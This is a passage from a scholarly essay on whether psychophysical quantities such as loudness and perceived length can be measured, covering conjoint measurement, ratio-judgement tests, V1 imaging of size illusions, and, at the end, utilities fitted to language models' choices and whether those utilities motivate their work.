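left soft + right medium > left medium + right soft.

Likewise, rank 8 is louder than rank 7, so

left medium + right loud > left loud + right medium.

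We can add these two lines and cancel "left medium" and "right medium", which appear on both sides. That leaves

left soft + right loud > left loud + right soft.

But those combinations have ranks 4 and 6, which is the opposite order. So no amounts can produce this table, even though the ranks rise along every row and column. The table violates a condition called double cancellation.

If the 4 and the 6 change places, adding amounts of 0, 1 and 2 for the left ear to amounts of 0, 1.5 and 3 for the right reproduces all nine ranks. Other amounts would also work, but the range of possible amounts narrows as the experimenter adds more closely spaced tones. In the ideal case, only the unit and the zero points remain free.

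An experimenter could test perceived length in the same way, by combining several physical lengths with several kinds of fin and asking which line looks longer. If each kind of fin multiplies perceived length by a constant, so that S = cL, the comparisons will satisfy double cancellation, because ln S = ln c + ln L. But the comparisons would be the same if we instead called ln c + ln L the perceived length and said that fins *add* an amount to it. Double cancellation tests whether two factors combine without interfering with each other, but it doesn't determine whether to describe the combination as a sum or a product.

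### Loudness across the two ears

Levelt and colleagues used 1,000 Hz tones at six levels in each ear, which made 36 combinations. By their count, a full set of comparisons would have taken 2,592 trials. They reduced this to 450 by assuming that strengthening the tone in one ear always makes the combination louder. Two listeners, apparently Riemersma and Bunt themselves, completed 18 series of trials between them. Double cancellation failed in only 1.4% of the cases where the ranks allowed a test.

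Levelt and colleagues then calculated the amounts that best fitted the ranks. Above 20 decibels, these followed power functions of sound pressure. The exponents were 0.44 and 0.61 for one listener's left and right ears, and 0.41 and 0.47 for the other's. These are fairly close to the usual 0.54 from magnitude estimation, even though the listeners had given no numbers. This supports Stevens's law in a way that further numerical judgements could not. The support is not fully independent, though, because they chose the zero points that made the power law fit best, and assumed that the ears' contributions add instead of multiplying.

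The test was also less demanding than it seems. Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, pointed out that the assumption about stronger tones had settled 82.64% of the comparisons in advance. Rankings based on those comparisons alone never violate double cancellation. Even if coin tosses decide the rest, the expected result is still perfectly additive. They also cite simulations with seven levels of one factor and five of the other, in which at least 68% of the rankings that met both the assumption and double cancellation had no additive solution.

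In one experiment, 12 listeners adjusted a tone in one ear until two combinations of left-ear and right-ear tones sounded equally loud. They did this at two frequencies and two overall levels, with larger differences between the ears than in most earlier experiments. If the two ears' contributions to loudness add, certain chains of matches should end at the same setting. At least one of two such checks failed in 33 of 48 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. But the average discrepancies were small, at 0.6 decibels for one check and 1.3 for the other.

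Gigerenzer and Strube suggested that the two ears' contributions to loudness add only when the tones they hear are fairly similar in level. In their model, when the levels differ by more than about 12 to 20 decibels, the louder tone alone determines the loudness. The model still gives every combination of tones a definite loudness, so a violation of additivity does not show that loudness lacks amounts. It may show only that the two ears' contributions interact.

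Other tests have given additivity more support. Hubner and Ellermeier (1993) describe an experiment by Schneider in which people compared sounds made of a 2 kHz and a 5 kHz tone, and fewer than 5% of the tests failed. They add that the original theory has no criterion for how many failures are too many, because it doesn't allow for inconsistent judgements. Falmagne proposed a probabilistic version in 1976 to deal with this. The judgements of children aged six and seven also satisfied double cancellation when they compared noises played to both ears, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on much practice with numbers.

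### Twice, three times and six times

Stevens's methods do depend on numbers. In 1996 the psychologist Louis Narens worked out what people's responses would have to be like for these methods to reveal ratios of intensity. He considered a task in which someone adjusts a stimulus until it seems, say, twice as intense as a standard, and identified two conditions that experiments can test:

- **Commutativity:** doubling and then tripling leads to the same stimulus as tripling and then doubling.
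- **Multiplicativity:** both of these lead to the same stimulus as "six times" in a single step.

Suppose someone asked to make a line "twice as long" makes it 1.9 times as long, and uses factors of 2.8 for "three times" and 5 for "six times". Starting from 50 mm, this person doubles the line to 95 mm and then triples that to 266 mm. In the other order, the line goes to 140 mm and then to 266 mm again. But "six times" produces only 250 mm, so the responses are commutative but not multiplicative. Someone who doubled a line by multiplying its length by 2 but "tripled" it by adding 100 mm would fail commutativity as well, ending at 200 mm in one order and 300 mm in the other.

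More generally, let W(p) be the factor by which S grows when someone is asked for "p times". Commutativity then always holds, because W(2) × W(3) = W(3) × W(2). Multiplicativity also requires W(2) × W(3) to equal W(6), which it does if people take number words literally, so that W(p) = p.

Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both conditions on ten people, including themselves. Participants adjusted 1,000 Hz tones, starting from standards of 40 and 55 decibels, and made each kind of adjustment 15 times. One typical listener reached 86.5 decibels by one two-step route and 86.9 by the other, but only 81.9 when asked for "six times as loud". On average across seven of the participants, the two-step routes ended about 5 decibels above the level chosen for "six times as loud" and 3.5 to 4 decibels above the level chosen for "seven times as loud".

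Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested whether errors building up over two steps had caused the discrepancy. They asked two of the participants to match the standard first and then make the result six times as loud, so that both routes had two steps. The discrepancy remained. Peißner found the same pattern in a parallel study of brightness.

*Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* (Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum, 2021) then extended the test across hearing and sight. Twenty people adjusted a noise to be, for example, three times as loud as a grey square was bright, and then adjusted the brightness of a new square relative to that noise.

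| What people adjusted | Commutativity held | Multiplicativity held |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness (Ellermeier and Faulhammer) | 17 of 19 tests | 1 of 17 tests |
| Brightness (Peißner) | 8 of 11 people | 1 of 10 people |
| Loudness and brightness in turn (Ellermeier and colleagues) | 33 of 40 tests | 23 of 40 tests |

The evidence for commutativity across senses is weaker than these counts suggest, because failing to detect a difference does not show that two settings are equal. Ellermeier and colleagues therefore also calculated how strongly each set of data favoured equality over a difference. The data favoured commutativity by more than three to one in only 8 of the 40 tests, and multiplicativity by that much in 15.

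Within one sense, "six times" typically fell short of the two-step result, but across the senses it tended to overshoot, so W(p) can't simply describe what a person means by "six". The two-sense experiment required a matching step before "six times", which may explain part of the difference.

Luce, Ragnar Steingrimsson and Narens had earlier asked people to go back and forth between tones of 1 and 2 kHz. All four people tested for commutativity satisfied it, as did four people in a similar experiment with coloured patches. But going to another frequency and back led to a different setting from staying on one frequency. The experimenters explained this by supposing that people judge intensity from different reference points in the two cases. Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) describe a wider programme of loudness experiments that also investigates the mathematical forms of W(p) and the psychophysical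 function.

Augustin and Maier tested both conditions on visual area, which is closer to perceived length. *What are we estimating* lists their experiment among several that support a factor W(p) but not the further restrictions of Stevens's power law. In a different kind of check, which involves length itself, people match the loudness of sounds to the lengths of lines. According to Ellermeier and colleagues, these matches fit the separate exponents for loudness and length. As with lines and lights, this agreement does not show that "twice as long" means twice the S.

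### Ratios that the number words do not name

Narens (2006) distinguishes two ways to interpret a request for "twice as loud". On the strong interpretation, the person produces a ratio of 2. On the weak interpretation, the person produces a definite ratio that may not be 2. If commutativity holds but multiplicativity fails, the results fit only the weak interpretation.

The failure of multiplicativity is a problem for the sone scale, which takes people's numbers at face value, and for the two-stage model of Curtis and colleagues, in which a power function relates sensations to numbers. A power function would distort the numbers but preserve multiplicativity, because 2ᵇ × 3ᵇ = 6ᵇ for any exponent b. The distortion must therefore have some other form, at least when people adjust a stimulus to fit a number. Ellermeier and Faulhammer doubt that Narens's conditions apply to the simplest kind of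 magnitude estimation, in which a person is given one stimulus at a time with no standard for comparison.

Commutativity is also weaker evidence for ratios than it appears, because adding fixed amounts satisfies it just as multiplying does. For example, someone who adds 50 mm to a line when asked to double it and 100 mm when asked to triple it would turn a 50 mm line into a 200 mm line, whichever instruction came first.

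Narens (1997), in *On Subjective Intensity and Its Measurement*, discusses the evidence behind Torgerson's suspicion that people make only one kind of comparison. Plotting the logarithm of a scale based on ratio judgements against a scale based on difference judgements usually gives a nearly straight line. In a later experiment, Ellermeier and colleagues had six people follow both kinds of instruction in turn, making a tone some number of times as loud and adding a fixed interval of loudness. The order of the two instructions made a detectable difference in only 6 of 24 conditions. Ellermeier and colleagues conclude that people use the same inner ratio scale for both tasks. The results suggest a single scale, but we could still take its logarithm and describe both tasks as adding.

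### What an orderly scale can belong to

Conjoint measurement answers part of von Kries's objection that nothing gives meaning to the equality of two steps in sensation. Suppose that raising the right-ear tone from 40 to 50 decibels exactly offsets lowering the left-ear tone from one level to another. If the same increase also offsets a different drop in the left ear, we can call the two left-ear steps equal, just as we call two gaps equal when the same rod fits both.

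Von Kries could reply that this is another convention, but it is one that experiments can undermine. If the ears interfered with each other, two left-ear steps might be equal when compared with one change in the right ear but unequal when compared with another.

A ranking can satisfy double cancellation without any private sensation behind it. A meter that adds the sound energy from two microphones and shows which of two combinations gives the larger total would satisfy it perfectly. When a person's ranking passes the test, we can propose an inner state whose amounts explain the ranking, but the result adds no support for the dualist's claim that this state is a private sensation.

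In his mathematics, Narens separates what can be observed from what is assumed about sensations. The observable part consists of the stimuli, their order, and which stimulus a person chooses in response to each one. To connect these choices with sensations, Narens assumes that each stimulus produces a sensation, that the person follows an instruction by some procedure that works on sensations, and that this procedure treats no degree of sensation as special. These assumptions may help to explain the observable pattern, but other inner processes could produce the same choices.

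### People as measuring devices

In 1972 Luce gave another reason for caution about psychophysical scales, arguing that they do not fit into the system of units that connects physical quantities. Every object's kinetic energy, for example, grows as the square of its speed. But the exponent relating loudness to the strength of a sound ranged from 0.15 to 0.50 across people. A tenfold increase in strength multiplies loudness by about 1.4 for someone at the bottom of this range and by about 3.2 for someone at the top. So no unit of loudness could have the same relation to the units of sound for everyone.

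Luce instead proposed treating the organism as a measuring device, like a spring used to weigh things. Some springs stretch further than others under the same weight, and a spring may stretch unevenly as the weight increases. We need to know how a spring stretches to weigh things with it, but that is a fact about the spring and not a new law about weight. Similarly, a loudness function would describe how a particular person responds to sound.

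This is a sensible way to deal with differences between people, though the range of exponents may exaggerate how much their sensations differ, as it seemed to for the students who judged weights. The exponents that Levelt and colleagues obtained without numbers also varied less, with the largest about 1.5 times the smallest, compared with more than three times in Luce's data. But they tested only two people, one of whom had noticeably different exponents in the two ears.

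### Two ways to measure the same line

Luce's proposal does not settle which numbers describe the person and which come from how we measure the stimulus. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) explain in *On the Relationship of the Psychological and the Physical in Psychophysics* that even length can be measured in more than one way. We normally combine two rods by laying them end to end, so rods of 3 and 4 cm make 7 cm. We could instead place them at a right angle and count the distance between their free ends as their combined length, which would be 5 cm. If we measure every rod by the square of its usual length, this kind of combination also becomes ordinary addition, because 9 + 16 = 25.

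The usual method is more familiar and convenient, but physicists could rewrite all their laws using the squared measure without losing anything. Narens and Mausfeld therefore propose an *equivalence principle*, that a psychological conclusion must not depend on which of these equally good physical measures the experimenter uses.

The size of a Weber fraction fails this requirement. If a person can just tell 100 mm from 102 mm, the fraction is 2% on the ordinary measure. On the squared measure the lengths become 10,000 and 10,404, so the fraction is 4.04%. If the same person's fraction for weight is 2.5%, they seem better at discriminating length than weight on the ordinary measure of length, but worse on the squared one. Nothing about the person has changed, so the comparison has no purely psychological meaning.

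Some conclusions are the same on both measures. If another person's fraction for length is 3%, it becomes 6.09% on the squared measure, and that person is less sensitive to length than the first on either measure. Weber's law also holds on both, because a fraction that is the same at every length on one measure is the same at every length on the other. The number of noticeable steps between two particular lines does not change either.

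Stevens's exponents are no better than Weber fractions for comparing senses, because they depend on how the stimulus is measured. An exponent of 1 for length becomes 0.5 if we use length squared as the measure, just as the exponent for loudness halves when we measure energy instead of pressure.

Comparing senses requires an additional psychological link, which people could provide by matching stimuli. Suppose someone matches a 100 mm line to a 100 g weight and a 200 mm line to a 200 g weight. If the smallest noticeable difference is 2% for length and 2.5% for weight, there are about 35 noticeable steps between the lines and 28 between the weights. The person therefore makes finer distinctions of length than of weight over this matched range, whichever physical measures we use.

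Narens and Mausfeld regard their principle as a theory of how the psychological and the physical are related, and they do not think an experiment could refute it. They apply it only where the two can be described separately, and they allow that further psychological facts can give more of the numbers a meaning. It may be possible to find such facts for length, because people can see two short lines joined end to end and judge whether they look as long as a third. If these judgements passed the tests that Campbell set for rods, the ordinary way of adding lengths would have a counterpart in how lines look.

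## What brain measurements add

Fechner divided psychophysics into two parts because bodily processes come between a stimulus and its sensation. Outer psychophysics relates sensations to stimuli, and inner psychophysics relates sensations to the bodily processes that directly underlie them. He had to start with outer psychophysics because nobody could yet observe those processes.

For perceived length, this adds a link to the chain. A line of length L produces a brain process of size B, which goes with a perceived length S, which leads to a response R:

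B = b(L)

S = s(B)

R = g(S)

The earlier function f combined the first two links. Fechner thought that B normally grows in proportion to the stimulus, so the logarithm in his law had to come from s, the link from brain process to sensation. He attributed exceptions to Weber's law to b, and expected s to hold without exception, as the law of gravity does for the planets. He admitted that these were "merely opinions and expectations".

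Someone else could put the logarithm in b and make S proportional to B. Recordings could determine b, since L and B are both physical, but not s. Nora and Omar, who always agree although their values of S differ, could have the same B for every line and differ only in s. To choose between them, we need both the recordings and an assumption about s, the simplest being that S is identical to B.

### Apparent size in the visual cortex

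The best-studied candidate for B is activity in the primary visual cortex, or V1, an area at the back of the brain. V1 maps the visual field, with neighbouring places responding to neighbouring parts of what we see, so a larger image in the eye activates a larger part of V1.

In *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006) tested whether the spread of activity across this area's map of the visual field depends on the size of an object's image on the retina or on how large the object looks. They showed people a picture of a hallway with a ball at the near or far end. Both balls spanned 6.5 degrees of the visual field, but people's size matches implied that the far one looked at least 17% larger. Five people then viewed the balls in an fMRI scanner, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve activity. Activity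 for the far ball spread about 20% further across the map.

The activity fades gradually, so Murray and colleagues needed a rule for where it ends. They took their cut-off from flat disks on a plain screen, where the response to a disk with a radius of 3.25 degrees had fallen to 22% of its maximum at the disk's true edge. With the same cut-off, the near ball had a radius of 2.9 degrees in V1 and the far ball 3.5. When people matched the balls to flat disks, their settings implied radii of 2.95 and 3.38 degrees.

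This is close agreement for such a small experiment, but other results fit less well. Two flat disks whose widths physically differed by 25% produced a 20% difference in spread, while two that differed by 33% produced only a 15% difference. When Murray and colleagues replaced the hallway with two slanting lines, the illusion shrank by at least 16%, but the average difference in V1 fell by more than half, to 9%, though most observers felt that the illusion was even weaker under scanning conditions.

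Ho and Schwarzkopf (2022), in *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position of static ...*, tested a Müller-Lyer figure with two flashing dots marking the ends of the shaft and steady black dots forming the fins. In ten people, V1 activity for the end dots peaked at places corresponding to 4.49 degrees from the centre of gaze with outspread fins and 3.98 degrees with folded fins. The same people's settings put the dots at 4.18 and 3.77 degrees. The fins made a difference of about 13% in V1 and 11% in the settings.

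Part of the shift in V1 may have come from the fins, since many places in V1 respond to both the fins and the end dots. Ho and Schwarzkopf repeated the analysis using only the places that did not overlap much with the fins, about a third of the total. Only six people had enough data left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that cells in V1 blend the end dots with the nearby fins, which would explain the illusion without Gregory's appeal to depth.

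In a second experiment, striped patches moved straight up or down while their stripes drifted sideways, which made the patches seem to move diagonally. The illusion was strong, but V1 activity followed the true path. So even if V1 reflects where the ends of a Müller-Lyer line appear to be, it does not reflect apparent position in general.

### One scan and two answers

Altan, Boyaci and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing*, showed ten people a photograph of a road with a car in the distance. The participants adjusted a second car, on a plain background, until it looked the same size. They then viewed the road scene, upright and upside down, in the scanner. The researchers estimated the car's size in V1 by simulating the activity that cars of many sizes would produce and finding the best match to the measured activity. They also estimated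 it by finding the point where the extra activity due to the car fell to zero.

| Measure of the distant car | Road upright | Road upside down |
|---|---|---|
| People's settings | 75% too large | 46% too large |
| Simulated car that best matched V1 activity | 32% too large | 17% too large |
| Point where the extra V1 activity reached zero | about 80% too large | about 30% too large |

By all three measures, the car looks larger when the road is upright, but the amount differs. With the road upright, V1 shows less than half of the illusion by one brain measure and all of it by the other, although both use the same scans. With the road upside down, even the second brain measure shows only about two thirds of the illusion. The results are much better evidence for the order of apparent sizes than for the amounts.

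Researchers must also choose whether to measure how far each ball extends in degrees of visual angle or in millimetres of cortex. V1 devotes far more of its surface to the centre of gaze than to the surroundings. Distance along the cortex from the centre of the map grows roughly as ln(1 + E/0.75), where E is the angle from the centre of gaze in degrees. The far ball in the hallway extends 21% further than the near one in degrees (3.5 against 2.9), but only about 10% further in millimetres of cortex by this formula.

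Both figures describe the same activity correctly. If S is how far activity spreads in V1, we still have to choose whether to measure it in degrees or millimetres. The two measures are related roughly by a logarithm, much like Nora's and Omar's scales. People's reports cannot settle the choice, because we can adjust the response function g to fit either unit.

### Letting behaviour choose the measure

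Researchers usually prefer the neural measure that agrees best with what people report. Ho and Schwarzkopf concluded that V1 is not a general map of apparent position because its activity did not match people's reports about the moving patches. Nobody would have taken this mismatch as evidence that the patches had looked as if they were moving straight.

Selecting a brain measure because it agrees with people's reports is a sensible way to search for the neural basis of appearance, but that agreement is then not independent evidence that the reports are accurate.

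The measure could become useful as a check once researchers had come to trust it in the way Luchetti describes for provisional standards. Suppose some pattern of brain activity closely followed loudness judgements in hundreds of ordinary listeners. Researchers could then test people like Warren's users of sound-level meters, who judged half the decibels to be half as loud. If their brain activity were the same as everyone else's for the same sounds, that would suggest the meter had changed how they used the word "half", not how loud things sounded to them. To conclude this, researchers would have to assume that the same activity goes with the same loudness in both groups.

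### Larger and smaller visual areas

Other studies compare people with each other. The surface area of V1 varies about threefold between individuals. Schwarzkopf, Song and Rees mapped it in thirty people and measured how strongly each person experienced two illusions (*The surface area of human V1 predicts the subjective experience of object size*, 2011). One was a version of the Ponzo illusion, set in a hallway like the one above. The other was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. People with a smaller V1 tended to experience stronger illusions, with correlations of −0.48 for the hallway illusion and −0.38 for the Ebbinghaus illusion.

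Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggested that the connections between nerve cells have a fixed physical reach. In a larger V1, the same reach would cover less of the visual field, so an object's surroundings would have less effect on how it looks. Puzzlingly, the strengths of the two illusions did not correlate significantly.

*Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1* (Schwarzkopf and Rees, 2013) found that the strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion correlated with the area of V1 mapped from brain activity, but not with the area estimated from anatomy alone. The area of V1 also did not correlate with how finely people could tell sizes apart, which fits the earlier distinction between how large something looks and how well someone can judge differences in its size.

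In 2026, Jastrzębowska and colleagues could not replicate the link between illusion strength and the area of V1. They measured 13 illusions in 30 people, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, and the strength of none of them correlated significantly with V1 area. Their one strong result was in another visual area, V3, where people with a *larger* area had a stronger vertical–horizontal illusion, in which an upright line and a level line of the same length look unequal.

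Thirty people is a small sample for this purpose. If the 2011 correlations were exactly right, a study of that size would have had a 56% chance of detecting the one for the Ebbinghaus illusion and a 79% chance for the hallway. It would miss both about 9% of the time if the two tests were independent. The replication also showed one version of the Ebbinghaus figure at half the original size, because an earlier paper had given radii as diameters. Despite these weaknesses, I would put little weight on the original finding. A related paper, *Cortical idiosyncrasies predict the perception of object size* (Moutsiana, de Haas and colleagues, 2016), linked errors in judging size to how broadly places in V1 respond. Jastrzębowska and colleagues point out that its analysis treated four measurements from each of ten people as forty independent ones.

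Even a reliable correlation would not make the area of V1 a candidate for S, because S has to change whenever a line looks longer, and a person's V1 does not grow when an experimenter adds fins to the line. The area of V1 could still help explain why the fins affect one person more than another.

### Being the magnitude, causing it or following it

Some brain activity changes from moment to moment with what people report, but this does not make it the mental magnitude. Krueger counted agreement with electrical recordings from the nervous system as evidence for his corrected scale of sensation. Suppose the nerve fibres from a burnt hand fire twice as often whenever a patient's pain rating doubles. The firing is still at most a cause of the pain rather than its intensity, because under a general anaesthetic the fibres can go on firing while the patient feels nothing.

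The opposite worry applies to V1, whose activity may come too late. Turning the road upside down keeps its lines and contrasts but makes the scene unfamiliar, and the effect in V1 weakens. Altan and colleagues take this as evidence that areas further along the visual pathway work out the scene and send signals back to V1. If so, the brain may already have estimated the car's size before V1 changes. *Difference thresholds in 3D space depend on perceived size, not depth* notes that this timing is hard to check with fMRI because the blood signal is slow.

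Fang, Boyaci and colleagues (2008), in *Attention-dependent representation of a size illusion in human V1*, found that the size effect in V1 disappeared when people attended to something else. The far ball's apparent size could be the spread of activity in V1 only if the ball also stopped looking larger to them. Whether it did is difficult to find out, because asking people how large the ball looks would draw their attention back to it.

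Experimenters can also intervene on the brain. *Rhythmic beta-frequency TMS over human right parietal cortex strengthens visual size illusions* reports that magnetic pulses over an area towards the top of the head strengthened the illusions. This is better evidence than a correlation that the area plays a causal role, but the pulses could have changed either how large things looked or how people judged their size.

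### When independent methods agree

In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019), the philosopher Alistair Isaac proposes a standard for deciding when a measured value is real. He accepts that scientists develop their theories and instruments together and can never compare a reading directly with the true value. But he argues that measurement can still reveal "fixed points", stable features of the world whose distances from each other do not depend on our interests or theories.

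On this view, measurement succeeds only if repeated readings fall close together (precision) and methods relying on different assumptions give the same value (convergence). Isaac's example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used the charge on falling oil drops and treated the same jiggling only as a source of error. Others got similar values from the blue of the sky and the glow of hot bodies. By 2014 physicists knew the number to at least nine significant figures.

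All these methods rely on the assumption that matter consists of particles, so their agreement does not test it. But none relies on an assumed value, and Isaac thinks they could not agree on the value unless something in the world fixed it. Scientists cannot make two distant numbers close by convention, the way they can redraw the boundaries of a category like "planet".

He also gives an example from vision. Researchers first used people's colour matches to work out how sensitive the eye's receptors are to different wavelengths. Later researchers recorded nerve firing in the retinas of animals such as cows and got very similar results. Behavioural and physiological measurements can therefore agree, though in this case both concerned a property of the receptors, not how strong a colour looks.

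The hallway experiment comes closest to doing the same for apparent size. The estimates from V1 activity and from people's matches were both about 2.9 degrees for the near ball and about 3.4 or 3.5 for the far one. The cut-off came from flat disks, not from reports about the balls. With five participants, the experiment falls far short of the precision Isaac has in mind, but it provides the right kind of evidence.

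The two methods agree, though, on which flat disk has the same effect as each ball. That answer is a physical size, and it would be the same whether S grew in proportion to the disk's size or with its logarithm. The agreement therefore supports a shared state behind the matches but doesn't establish any particular ratios between that state's values.

A realist can reasonably say that such experiments have begun to find the physical basis of perceived size. V1 may be only part of that basis, and the failure with moving patches suggests that different appearances depend on different areas. A neural measure would help the realist more if it predicted several kinds of judgement, such as matches and how heavy an object feels, without needing a new cut-off for each.

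For a dualist, the scanner has detected only something that accompanies S. Corcoran (2024), in *Measurement and mind*, accepts Isaac's realism but stresses that measuring an experience always requires a physical stand-in. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, a 2026 paper on perception, likewise describes perceived magnitudes as private and says we must infer them from behaviour. No brain recording can refute this position. But the more fully brain activity explains people's settings, the less reason those settings give us to believe in a further private amount. Fechner's own view of mind and body also casts doubt on this amount. If sensation and brain process are one reality seen from two sides, a logarithmic law between them might only reflect two ways of numbering the same thing.

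A behaviourist can accept all the findings, because a brain scan is as publicly observable as a key press, and can treat them as physiology that explains how people produce their responses. A difficulty arises if two people respond identically to every line but differ in the brain activity that tracks apparent length in everyone else. A realist would have some reason to think that the same line looks different to the two of them. A behaviourist has to say that it looks the same to both and that only their physiology differs.

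## Quantities inferred from the behaviour of AI systems

Economists have a similar dispute about utility, a number they assign to each option so that the options a person chooses have higher numbers than the ones they reject. Like perceived length, utility is supposed to come between two observable things, in this case the options and the choice. Researchers now also fit utilities to the answers of AI systems, and they disagree about whether the numbers describe anything inside those systems.

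### Utility as a state of mind or a summary of choices

Suppose someone finds €40 exactly as attractive as a coin toss for €100 or nothing. In the standard theory, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their chances, so the utility of €40 is halfway between those of nothing and €100. We could give nothing, €40 and €100 the utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, or 10, 15 and 20. Both sets predict the same choices, but €100 has twice the utility of €40 in the first set and only a third more in the second. Utility therefore has an interval scale, like Celsius. If the person never faces a gamble, their choices reveal only the order of their preferences.

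Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, ask what such numbers stand for. A behaviourist in their sense treats preferences and utilities as redescriptions of what people do, and a mentalist treats them as states as real as electrons. Behaviourism went out of fashion in psychology but stayed influential in economics. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics", in which two theories that predict the same choices count as the same theory.

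Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Likewise, an economist can accept only choices as evidence and still hold that preferences cause them. Dietrich and List add that our best economic theories refer to preferences, so we should provisionally believe in preferences, just as we believe in the particles of our best physics.

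In the simplest cases, it matters little whether an inferred quantity is real. A consistent set of choices between guaranteed outcomes can correspond to exactly one ranking, which then adds no information to the choices. Other choices have several possible explanations, as in an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the medium and small apples are left. No fixed ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may want the host's approval. Both explanations fit the two choices, but they could predict different behaviour once the host leaves the room.

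Dietrich and List recognise a preference partly by its role in motivating action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. Even if that is right, the mentalist's claim covers much more behaviour than the original choices. For example, someone who prefers one outcome to another should also be willing to work harder for the preferred one, and researchers have tested this on AI systems.

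### From forced choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then calculated how often the model picked each outcome. A model that always answered "A" would therefore pick each outcome in a pair 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent.

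To turn the percentages into a scale, they used a model named after Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who developed it in the 1920s for comparisons between stimuli. It resembles signal detection theory in assuming that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that the higher of the two momentary values decides the choice. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then

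P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For example, if the kayak has an average utility of 1, ten dollars has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

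The spacing of these utilities depends on the assumption of bell curves, much as it did for d′. Gambles provide a second way to determine it. If the kayak lies halfway between two other outcomes on the fitted scale, it should be as attractive as a coin toss between them. Larger models came closer to meeting this condition, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election. The basic model of choice doesn't guarantee this agreement, so it is better evidence than a good fit to the choices. It still doesn't determine the spacing completely, because we could replace every utility U with e^U if we also replaced the ordinary average with a geometric one.

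In the best-known result, on the value of human lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve with the same form as Fechner's law, U = a ln N + b, where N is a number of people and a and b can differ between countries. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the curves implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan.

An exchange rate, like a Müller-Lyer match, pairs two observable quantities, in this case numbers of people. It would stay the same if we stretched the inner scale in any way that preserved its order, so it doesn't show that utility has amounts, although it does require the choices to have a consistent order.

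### Adding a neutral option

That order can disappear when researchers change the rating scale. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries.

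The forced choices may still have been meaningful. People who say they cannot tell two weights apart often still do better than chance at picking the heavier one when they have to choose. The neutral option might hide a weak preference in the same way. But a preference that the model never expresses when it can decline to choose is poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten people to save one. Adding the neutral option to other comparisons would be a useful further test. If the model still picked the kayak over ten dollars but treated all lives as equal, the fitted scale would be more believable for possessions than for lives.

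Khan and colleagues found that other small changes mattered. They gave five models 180 survey questions with published answers from 15 countries. Reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. Asking for reasons first significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions.

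Sensitivity to context is not by itself a reason to reject an inner scale, since the perceived length of a line in the Müller-Lyer illusion also depends on the fins at its ends. But the fins affect almost everyone in much the same way, and someone who believes fitted utilities are real would need to show that question format has similarly regular effects. Mazeika and colleagues also tested their utilities by changing the questions in ways that should not affect their meaning, so part of the disagreement is over how much variation is compatible with a single scale.

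The problem also arises when models judge other people's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, can reproduce the numbers models give after reading a description of what a user wants. As the title indicates, these numbers are not very consistent with one another.

### Whether the preferred outcome motivates better work

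Zhou and Ackerman tested the motivating role directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted separate utilities for seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, over outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the outcomes. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman varied the prompts in ways unrelated to the fitted utilities.

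| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome high on the model's scale | Winning funds an outcome low on the scale | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to perform well | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

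The first figure is not statistically distinguishable from 50%. Larger gaps in utility had no detectable effect either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than having nothing at stake.

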